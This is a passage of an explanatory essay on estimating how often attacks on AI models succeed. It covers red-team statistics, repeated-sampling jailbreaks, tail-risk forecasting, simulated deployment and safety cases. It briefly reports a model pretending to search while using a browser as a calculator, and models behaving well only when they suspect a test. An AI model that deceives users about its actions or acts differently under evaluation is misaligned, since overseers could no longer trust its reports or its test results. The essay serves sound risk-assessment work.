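The rate per response is still unknown, but according to Kaur, the card reports that one of the four prompts produced harm in about half of its five responses. If that means two or three, between 5 and 18 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.3% to 1.1%. Even the exact number would not be enough to calculate an interval, because the card doesn't report how closely the five responses to each prompt agreed. If they always agreed, the 1,640 responses would carry no more information than 328 trials.

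### The same problem in software reliability

A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider this reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But they argue that nobody can show in advance that a complex program meets the requirement.

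They start with an observer who knows almost nothing about the failure rate and watches the program run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program thus has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has, so it must already have run for a billion clean hours to have a 50% chance of a billion more. After 1,000 clean hours, its chance of lasting another million is about one in a thousand.

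A more confident observer can reach a stronger conclusion, but only by assuming most of it from the start. Littlewood and Strigini ask what an observer would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the program has an even chance of lasting another million. In one of their examples, the observer must already have given it a 46% chance of lasting that long. They admit that the ignorant observer's prior is unrealistic, but other reasonable priors would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

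Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testing one copy would take about 1.1 million years on average to produce a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years.

One proposed way around this was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that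 some inputs are difficult for everyone. An insurer with two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would make the same mistake of assuming independence if it concluded that only one attack in 10,000 gets past both. Checking that figure directly would take about 30,000 clean attempts.

A red team can make many more attempts before launch than the 100 attacks the insurer expects in a year. Tests of a flight-control program cannot get far ahead of use, because the program may receive ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, the same demonstration would take 16 days. The insurer also only needs to tell a rate of 1% from a rate of 5%. The engineers' pessimism applies mainly to harms that would be unacceptable even once in a million attempts.

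Looking back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which no claim is credible. Other writers had credited them with one, but they said the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can collect. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the test set-up, and the program that decides if an output is correct, can be trusted. The same doubt applies to a red team's judge. If the judge recognises only 90% of successes, the bound from 299 clean attempts rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, but if it cannot recognise some kind of harm at all, no number of attempts will reveal that harm.

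### Adding evidence from before the test

If testing alone is not enough, the rest of the evidence has to come from somewhere else. One candidate is the developer's record. Starting from ignorance, if all n of a developer's earlier systems met a requirement, the probability that the next one will is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes out of ten, this is 92%. Littlewood and Strigini add that the new system may differ from the earlier ones in some important way, so it may not belong to the same population. Evidence meant to make up for a small reference class therefore needs its own reference class.

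Later work on reliability found a more economical way to use such evidence. The assessor states only the few prior beliefs that she can defend, then calculates with the least favourable prior that fits them. Suppose the insurer's engineers are 90% sure that attacks on the assistant succeed at most 0.1% of the time, and the insurer wants to show that the rate is no higher than 1%. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 0.1% and the other 10% just above 1%. After n clean attempts, the probability that the rate is at most 1% is then at least

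0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 83 clean attempts. The rule of three requires 299, though its 95% is a different kind of figure. If the engineers are only 50% sure, it takes 326 attempts, so a weak prior belief doesn't reduce the testing needed.

The engineers therefore need evidence for their 90%. By the formula for track records, eight earlier assistants, all with rates of at most 0.1%, would be enough. But showing through testing that an assistant's rate is that low takes about 3,000 clean attempts, or 24,000 for all eight. Relying on prior evidence still requires testing, but a developer can do it once and many customers can use the results.

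Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, apply the same cautious approach to independence. The assessor includes her doubts about whether the tests are independent in the calculation, instead of assuming that they are. If, for example, there is a 10% chance that all the attempts share a single outcome, no number of clean attempts can reduce the odds of an unacceptable rate by more than a factor of about ten.

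Prior evidence can also support the claim that a fault is absent altogether. In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini point out that good engineering is evidence that a program has no relevant fault, but is weak evidence about whether its failure rate is, for example, one in 10,000. The insurer could remove the assistant's connection to the payment system, so that no attack could change a customer's payment details. If its engineers are 99% sure that the connection is gone, and 5% of attacks would succeed if it were not, the next attack has a 0.05% chance of success. Ruling out any higher rate by testing alone would take about 6,000 clean attempts. But the engineers' 99% is an estimate, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

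## From one attempt to a whole deployment

The insurer's assistant will run for months and receive many attacks, so even a low success rate per attack can add up to a high chance of at least one success. If each of n attacks succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose ten attacks arrive in one month. At class A's rate of 2% per attack, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. Using the range from Kyburg's rules, 0.3% to 7.6% per attack, the chance is between 3% and 55%. Over the 100 attacks that the company expects in a year, the chance is 87% at class A's rate and between 26% and nearly 100% using Kyburg's range.

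When the rate is uncertain, putting its average into this formula gives too high a probability. If rates of 1% and 5% are equally likely, the average is 3%, and the formula gives 95% for the year. The right answer is 81%, the average of the 63% it gives for the lower rate and the 99% it gives for the higher one.

The chance of at least one success matters most when a single success would be very harmful, for example if one attack could expose every customer's file. The decision about the €30,000 safeguard depends instead on the expected number of successes, which is n × p. This formula holds even if the attacks are not independent, provided each succeeds with probability p.

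*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that picking out successes from many responses can amplify a judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses at random, a system that never fails still has a 60% chance of a recorded failure within 90 attempts.

### When attacks depend on each other

Suppose ten attackers copy the same attack from a website, and there is a 2% chance that it works on the insurer's assistant. Either all ten succeed or none does. The chance of at least one success that month is then 2%, compared with 18% if the attempts were independent, but a month with any success costs €100,000, so the expected loss is still €2,000.

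One successful attack can also make later attacks more likely to succeed. Suppose the first success of the year becomes public, and half of later attacks succeed because the attackers copy it. With 100 attacks and an initial success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success stays at 87%, but the expected number of successes rises from 2 to about 29. If the insurer instead notices the first success immediately and permanently fixes the weakness, the expected number falls to 0.87.

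The insurer's speed of response can therefore matter more than the rate it is estimating. If attackers copy successful attacks, the insurer should expect about 19 successes a year with a 1% rate and no fix, but about one with a 5% rate and an immediate fix. The red team's table doesn't show how quickly attackers share what works or how quickly the insurer would notice.

### The same average can hide different risks

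AI models generate text partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour in a single answer. If each attempt is one answer to one query, the red team's expected success rate is the average elicitation probability of its queries.

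As the two ways of counting successes showed, very different patterns can have the same average. The table compares three patterns that average 2%, including a beta distribution with a weight of 50 attempts. It gives the chance of at least one success when somebody picks a query at random and keeps repeating it:

| Pattern | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every query works 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 87% | nearly 100% |
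| Beta distribution with a mean of 2% | 2% | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| 2% of queries always work, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

If the attacker instead tries 100 different queries once each, all three patterns give 87%. So to extrapolate from a per-attempt rate to a whole deployment, the insurer needs to know whether attackers will repeat the same query or try different ones.

The patterns also differ in what they imply for a single attack. If every query has the same 2% chance of working, the insurer learns nothing about the next attack's chances by reading it. If 2% of queries always work and the rest never do, the next attack's true probability is 0% or 100%, and the 2% only reflects that the insurer doesn't know which kind of query it will be. Copying is also much more dangerous in this second pattern, because a query that has worked once will work for everybody instead of having only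 a 2% chance the next time.

In Anthropic's coding tests of Claude Opus 5, the risk varied between scenarios. If attacks had been equally likely to succeed in every scenario, at least one attack would have succeeded in about two-thirds of the scenarios, but this happened in only about a third.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how variation in elicitation probability between queries affects repeated tries. For a single query with an elicitation probability of 2%, the chance that every try fails drops from 13% after 100 tries to about two in a billion after 1,000. The average over many queries declines much more slowly, because queries with tiny elicitation probabilities keep failing. In the beta example, 33% of queries still have no success after 100 tries, and 5% have none after 1,000. The paper reports both patterns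 in data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. One model, Llama 3 8B, was an exception to the slow average decline, because every request eventually worked on it and no resistant ones remained.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* turns this into a forecast. If the elicitation probabilities follow a beta distribution, then for large numbers of tries

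unbroken after N tries ≈ unbroken after n tries × (n/N)^α

where α is the distribution's mean multiplied by its weight. With 100 tries per query, this formula predicted the share of queries broken after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. For the Claude Opus 5 coding tests, α is about 0.22, so 2,000 attempts per scenario would break roughly 60% of the scenarios, up from about a third. That assumes the attempts are independent. The paper also found that one attack method did worse than another with a single try but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single tries may not hold for a persistent attacker.

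### How often a "safe" query fails

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful questions from each of five small open models, without using any attack method. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. Over 10,000 answers per question, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions and Qwen to 64%. For the most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

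Judge errors may account for some of this increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of completely safe questions. But the differences between the models suggest that much of the increase is real, unless the judge made far more mistakes on some models than on others.

Angell and colleagues also had another AI model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning. The rewording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one question to the model Phi-4, it raised the estimate from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Even "this query" is therefore a narrow reference class, because its frequency may not apply to the same request in different words.

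### Forecasting the worst query

A test of 1,000 queries will probably miss a query that is one in 100,000, although a large service may receive many of them. Jones and colleagues try to predict how dangerous such queries are from the test queries that came closest to working. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries, for example by collecting many answers to each.
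2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share S of all queries that would score higher than each. For the top score among 1,000 queries, S is about one in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n. This gives the score that one query in n exceeds, which one converts back into a probability.

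The result is a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n live queries. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the share of cases above a high threshold falls roughly exponentially as the threshold rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a roughly straight line.

For example, suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log p by the same factor, here two-thirds. The forecast is then 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 13% for the worst of 100,000, even if no query in the test worked more than about 1% of the time.

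From the forecast tail, one can also calculate the chance of at least one failure when each of n different queries gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for independent attempts with a separate probability for each query.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured the elicitation probabilities for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both released in 2024, and for the base models from which Anthropic had trained them. They then used small samples of the queries to forecast the worst query in much larger samples. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

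Across all the settings in the main comparison, with test sets as small as 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, so a method that errs on the high side has some appeal.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. But most of the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

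These tests mostly used the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate without collecting any answers. A smaller, more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku used 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted any answer that contained a key term. The average error was about a factor of 1.5, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

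All these results assume, as Jones and colleagues state, that the test queries and the live queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt to the model. The insurer has reason to doubt both assumptions. It also has too little data. Repeating each of the twelve attempts in class D many times would give it only twelve elicitation probabilities, and the top ten of those would be most of the sample rather than its tail.

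### Later tests of the forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to toxic messages that real users had sent to a chatbot. They tested eleven open models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 messages to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

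They trace such errors to three causes. The first is chance in the ten highest scores, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high. The second is that the tail may curve, which can make the forecast wrong in either direction. The third is a rare kind of query that the test misses. If one query in 1,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a random test of 250 queries has a 78% chance of including none, while a deployment of 2,050 queries has an 87% chance of receiving at least one. The line is then fitted to ordinary queries only and the forecast is too low, even though both sets of queries came from the same distribution.

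This result doesn't refute the earlier one, because the models, queries and behaviour were all different, but it means the insurer can't rely on the 34% as a general rate of underestimation. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining models to make their tails straighter and forecasts more accurate. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60, but the language models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters.

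Angell and colleagues had better results with forecasts for their reworded questions. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to a test set and used it to reliably predict the worst-query risk in the rest. This was fairly easy because nearly every question in the rest also appeared in the test set with different wording.

### Other ways to estimate rare failures

Jones's method needs the elicitation probability of each test query, and measuring a probability of one in 10,000 by repeating the query takes tens of thousands of answers. Several newer methods require fewer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that better estimates for single queries could be used in Jones's forecasts.

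Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect answers from the copy, and weight each by how much less likely the original is to give it:

estimate = average of [P_original(answer) / P_copy(answer)] × h(answer)

h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. If 10% of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimate for the original is 0.01%. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

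Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), blend the original model with a less safe version in different proportions, measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original model alone. For example, if blends containing 70%, 80% and 90% of the original complied 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, the forecast for the original would be 0.01%. They tested whether the method could identify the requests that a small model, Qwen 3 4B, would comply with at least once in 100,000 answers. The method did as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. They warn that the trend, a straight line on a log scale, is an empirical finding that may not hold elsewhere.

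Both methods require access to the model's internal workings or word probabilities, so the developer could use them but the insurer probably couldn't. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only queries and responses. It breaks a rare event into stages of increasing severity. If one query in ten reaches the first level, and a tenth of the queries at each level reach the next, then one in 10,000 reaches the fourth. Eshra and colleagues applied the method to overlong responses, including those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 evaluations. But the queries came from an artificial distribution, and they say their figures don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

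The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the more ambitious aim of estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding a query that causes one. Suppose a model would act catastrophically only if 20 internal features were strongly active at once. If each is active for one query in 100, and they are independent, the probability is 1 in 10⁴⁰. Testing could not measure a probability that small, but someone who understood the model's internal structure could calculate it. The obvious weakness is the assumption of independence, which engineers also wrongly made about failures in separately written versions of a program. In the Center's experiments, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

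### Forecasts compared with live traffic

A forecast is best tested against what happens after release, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply, and had the new model write one instead. They used the share of new replies with a given kind of misbehaviour as their forecast for the new model, then measured the same share in live conversations after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

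OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and that the largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. For one behaviour, using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the live rate was 35.2. In a service with a million one-reply sessions a year, that is the difference between 17 cases and 352. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, and think better engineering could reduce them.

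They also compared the simulation's forecasts with results on difficult prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before. For behaviours whose live rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. Difficult prompts resemble a red team's attacks in some ways, so this is a reason to doubt that a change in attack success rate predicts a change in live harm.

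For GPT-5.4, however, using the previous model's live rate as the forecast worked about as well on average as the simulation, because many rates had barely changed. The simulation did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed substantially. For a company that already runs a similar service, its previous rate may be a good reference class until something important changes.

GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations, whereas it recognised nearly all traditional tests. Using simulated conversations therefore reduces the risk that a model behaves well only because it suspects a test.

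For the insurer, the study is most relevant to accidents in ordinary sessions. The conversations were sampled from normal use, not attacks, so the comparison does not show how well a red team's success rate predicts the success of live attacks. The method also cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one message in 200,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but a service with a hundred million conversations would have ten such failures on average.

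## What to do when no suitable class exists

The insurer has never run an assistant like this one, so it has no earlier rate of its own, and class E in its table is still empty. A suitable class can be missing because nobody has tested the setting, because the system has changed since the test, or because nobody can say which features make two deployments alike. More testing helps with some of these problems more than others.

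### Three reasons why a class can be missing

An untested setting is the easiest case to deal with. The insurer can fill class E by paying for several hundred attempts on its own assistant in Spanish. If it has to set a budget before the results arrive, it can borrow figures from a better-documented risk, such as fraud on its website. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) calls these stand-ins "lookalike distributions" and recommends them only until direct data on the AI system exist. Choosing a stand-in raises the reference class problem again, because someone has to judge which risks are similar, but the choice is explicitly temporary.

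When the system has changed, part of the old record may still be usable. Suppose 12 of a red team's 400 attempts on the insurer's assistant succeeded, a rate of 3%. The insurer then adds a filter that checks each action before the assistant takes it. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes running such a filter over the old records. If the filter would have allowed every action in an attempt, the old outcome still applies.

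Suppose the filter would have stopped 60 of the 400 attempts, including 9 of the 12 successes. If a stop ends the session before any harm occurs, three successes remain and the success rate falls to 0.75%. But if the filter only refuses the action and the assistant can try something else, the records don't show what would have happened next. Between 3 and 63 attempts could then have succeeded, or 0.75% to 15.75%. Rerunning those 60 attempts from the point of refusal would narrow the range.

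In an experiment with an AI agent in a test environment, Zhao and colleagues found that records of 7,200 runs were not enough to decide whether to approve either of two filters. Rerunning only the blocked runs led to the same decisions as live testing, with about half as many calls to the agent.

This works only if nothing else has changed. The developer might update the model without announcing it or changing the product's name, and the old records may then be misleading, so the insurer should ask to be notified of updates. A new model may respond differently at every step, and if it does, the insurer needs a new test. Anthropic announced the successor to Claude Fable 5.1 about ten weeks after the date on that model's system card, so a three-month test could be out of date before it ends.

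Testing helps least when nobody knows which features matter. The insurer's assistant might be most like other insurers' chatbots, other software that can change payment details, or other services in their first year. Tests can show that a list of features is incomplete, but not that it is complete. For example, if two assistants match on every listed feature, but attacks succeed 4 times in 400 on one and 20 times in 400 on the other, the list probably omits something that matters. Cheng's model selection can only compare classes that somebody has proposed. If nobody has observed the harm, there are no outcomes to check the list against.

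### Declining to give a number

One response is to state no probability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this response for one risk, human extinction caused by AI, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for that risk.

One way to estimate a risk is by induction from past cases, which needs a reference class. Forecasters have suggested animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but we can't infer from either whether people could lose control of a superintelligent AI. The other way is deduction from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

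When no suitable class exists, the estimate rests on subjective judgement, and experts' judgements differ widely. After months of trying to persuade each other in a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100, while forecasting experts gave 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

Forecasters' track records can't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Someone could therefore exaggerate very small risks for a whole career and nobody could prove it. They conclude that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of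 such numbers, because it could not justify them to the people affected.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit this conclusion to public policy and allow that forecasts may help companies. Extending it to the insurer's assistant would need a separate argument, which is weak for ordinary attacks because telling a success rate of 1% from one of 5% takes hundreds of attempts, not a hundred million forecasts. They also describe the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree, and suggest that estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data. The insurer's figures vary much more, by a factor of five, but less than the AI experts' estimates, the middle half of which varied by a factor of 48.

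The argument applies better to harms that are both rare and new, such as an unforeseen failure that exposes every customer's file. Testing can't measure a rate of one in ten million, and extrapolations from milder failures aren't backed by physics, as the asteroid estimates are. A regulator who wanted to ban such assistants would also have to justify the ban to the companies and customers it affected.

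However, an insurer that declines to estimate the attack success rate still has to decide whether to buy the €30,000 safeguard. Going without it makes financial sense only if fewer than 3% of attacks succeed, so the insurer has to act as if the rate were above or below 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. For the insurer, one such policy might be to wait a day before changed payment details take effect. A reader commented below the essay that the risk could also turn out to be high, so the policies should be good ones in that case too. This is a fair objection, since a measure cheap enough for a negligible risk may be far too weak for a serious one.

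### Building the number from parts

The other response is to break the harm into steps and estimate each one. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure from the probabilities of smaller events, such as component failures.

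Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, apply the method to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote their formula for a harmful scenario:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose the insurer worries about a hidden weakness that would let an outsider change customers' payment details. All the numbers here are invented:

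| Step | Estimate | Range | Possible reference classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant has such a weakness | 10% | 3.3–30% | The insurer's earlier software; other companies' AI assistants |
| Somebody uses it within a year, if it exists | 20% | 6.7–60% | Fraud on the insurer's website; fraud at online banks |
| The insurer loses money, if somebody uses it | 25% | 12.5–50% | Past payment fraud by phone; past payment fraud by email |

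The chance of a loss by this route within a year is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.5%. The first two estimates could be off by a factor of three in either direction and the third by a factor of two. If all three are off in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 18, so the range runs from about 0.03% to 9%.

Independent errors would partly cancel. If the errors are spread symmetrically on a log scale, the combined estimate has a range of 0.09% to 2.7%, a factor of about 5.5 either side of the central value, at the same confidence level as the ranges for the steps. Murray and colleagues do this kind of calculation by simulation. Experts give a best estimate and an interval for each quantity, and a computer repeatedly draws values from the resulting distributions and combines them.

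The narrower range depends on the assumption of independence. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report that most current models of AI risk make this assumption and that it is rarely justified. Checking it gets harder as a model includes more quantities, since five quantities form 10 pairs that might be related and ten form 45. The insurer's engineers could easily make related errors. If they underestimate attackers' skill, they may set too low both the probability that a weakness exists and the probability that someone will find it.

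Each step also has its own reference class problem. The table lists two possible classes per step. If their rates differ by a factor of three at every step, the highest of the eight possible answers is 27 times the lowest. Each class must also fit the condition in its step. The 25% might come from ordinary payment fraud, but someone who can find a hidden weakness in software may also be better at getting the money out, and the insurer may have no records of fraud by such people.

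Breaking up the problem still helps. The insurer may have hundreds of records of payment fraud and can pay for a test of the first step, so it no longer has to guess the whole probability at once. It can also compare safeguards without knowing the overall probability. A safeguard that cuts the first probability by 80% reduces this risk more than one that halves the second, whatever the three probabilities are. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that two models can give different estimates of the expected damage but identify the same measures as reducing it most.

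A more serious weakness is that the result covers only the routes to harm that somebody thought of. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many current estimates of AI risk are lower bounds, which are useful for comparing safeguards but not for showing that a system is safe. Wisakanto and colleagues add that nobody can yet split an AI model into parts with known failure rates, as an engineer can split a power grid into generators and transformers. They therefore use broad bands of likelihood instead of exact probabilities, and have assessors write down their assumptions.

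Such estimates are also hard to check. As Jackson and colleagues point out, only outcomes can show that a model of catastrophic risk is accurate, but the model's purpose is to avoid those outcomes. The insurer can at least compare some of its estimates with a year or two of experience. Even if it is hard to check, a range of 0.09% to 2.7% with stated assumptions is more useful than no number, provided nobody mistakes it for the assistant's total risk.

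### Deciding without a point estimate

The insurer may not need a best estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes risk researcher Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's levels of analysis, which progress from naming the hazard to the worst case, a plausible upper bound, a best estimate, and curves showing how likely each size of loss is. The insurer can stop at the first level that settles the decision. Suppose software outside the AI model limits the assistant to 20 changes of payment details a day, with one payment of at most €500 per change, and staff review every change each evening. This kind of fraud can then cost at most €10,000 before staff can notice it. Calculating that bound doesn't require a probability, but the bound holds only if the limits work.

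When the decision does depend on a rate, the insurer can set a ceiling and launch only if its upper bound on the rate is below that ceiling. (Williamson's rule of taking the value closest to one half has the same effect for rare harms.) *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a safety margin to allow for later changes in the system, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. It also reports that developers often leave this margin out. With a ceiling of 3% and a margin of a factor of two, the insurer would need an upper bound of 1.5%, which takes 199 clean attempts instead of 99.

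Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that new models had reached a dangerous level of capability.

Another option is to compare the assistant with the system it replaces. Suppose the same testers try to change customers' payment details and succeed in 12 of 200 attempts through the insurer's call centre and 3 of 200 through the assistant. If real fraudsters would succeed twice as often on both, the assistant is still safer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a similar comparison for a developer, subtracting the estimated risk without the AI system from the estimated risk with it.

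The comparison can mislead if the new system fails differently from the one it is compared with. A fraudster who deceives one call-centre worker has to start again with the next, but may be able to exploit the same weakness in the assistant against every customer. Repeated comparisons can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each new version is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the risk more than doubles after eight versions.

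The insurer can also create the missing class by releasing the assistant in stages. Bengio and colleagues list staged release as one way to keep more options open if something goes wrong. If the insurer starts with 5% of its customers, and attacks and sessions fall in proportion, it can expect about five attacks and 50,000 sessions in a year. Fifty thousand sessions without an accident would put an upper bound of about 60 per million on the accident rate. But at five attacks a year, it would take about 20 years to collect the 99 failed attacks, with no successes, needed to rule out a 3% success rate. A small release therefore limits the damage from attacks but provides little evidence about them, so the insurer should also have a red team attack the live system.

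The early customers may not be typical either, and attackers may wait until the service is large enough to be worth their time, so the insurer needs to keep monitoring as the service expands. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU code requires monitoring after release, but current practice is mostly voluntary and fragmented.

### Joining several kinds of evidence in a safety case

Bengio and colleagues describe a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A safety case suits the insurer because no single reference class reflects everything the insurer knows. The main claim might be that fraud through the assistant will cost less than €20,000 a year. Three smaller claims could support it: the payment limits work, attackers rarely get past the identity check, and staff notice fraud within a day. The evidence would come from an engineering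 review, a red-team test and a practice exercise.

For such an argument to work, the insurer must be very sure of each claim. If all three claims must be true, and they are independent, the insurer must be just over 98% sure of each to be 95% sure of all three. With ten claims, it would have to be about 99.5% sure of each. Murray and colleagues mention this as a general difficulty with putting numbers on safety cases.

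*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* points out that safety cases often replace an untestable claim with a related testable one. The insurer would do this if it used "the red team rarely got past the identity check" in place of "criminals will rarely get past it". That substitution assumes that the red team's attacks and criminals' attacks belong to the same class, and an orderly argument can hide this assumption.

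The same work describes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's criticism that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that a convincing argument can hide failures nobody examined. She recommends that they try to show the system is unsafe instead. Ziosi and colleagues also doubt whether safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as AI, because safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. The method is more promising for the insurer, whose assistant does one job under fixed limits, than for a general-purpose model, particularly if the insurer pays someone else to challenge the argument.

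### Fixing the class before the test

With any of these methods, people can choose a class to get the answer they want without saying anything false. The developer's sales staff would like the insurer to use the 1% figure for other languages, and a company selling the safeguard would prefer the 5% figure for tool access.

Analysts have the same freedom when they choose the event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that one system can count as low-risk per interaction and high-risk per year.

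The remedy is to choose the class and the event before anyone sees the results. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in each of ten classes, and a red team makes 50 attempts in each. A class chosen in advance has a 36% chance of showing no successful attacks, but there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten will show none, and someone choosing afterwards could report that one.

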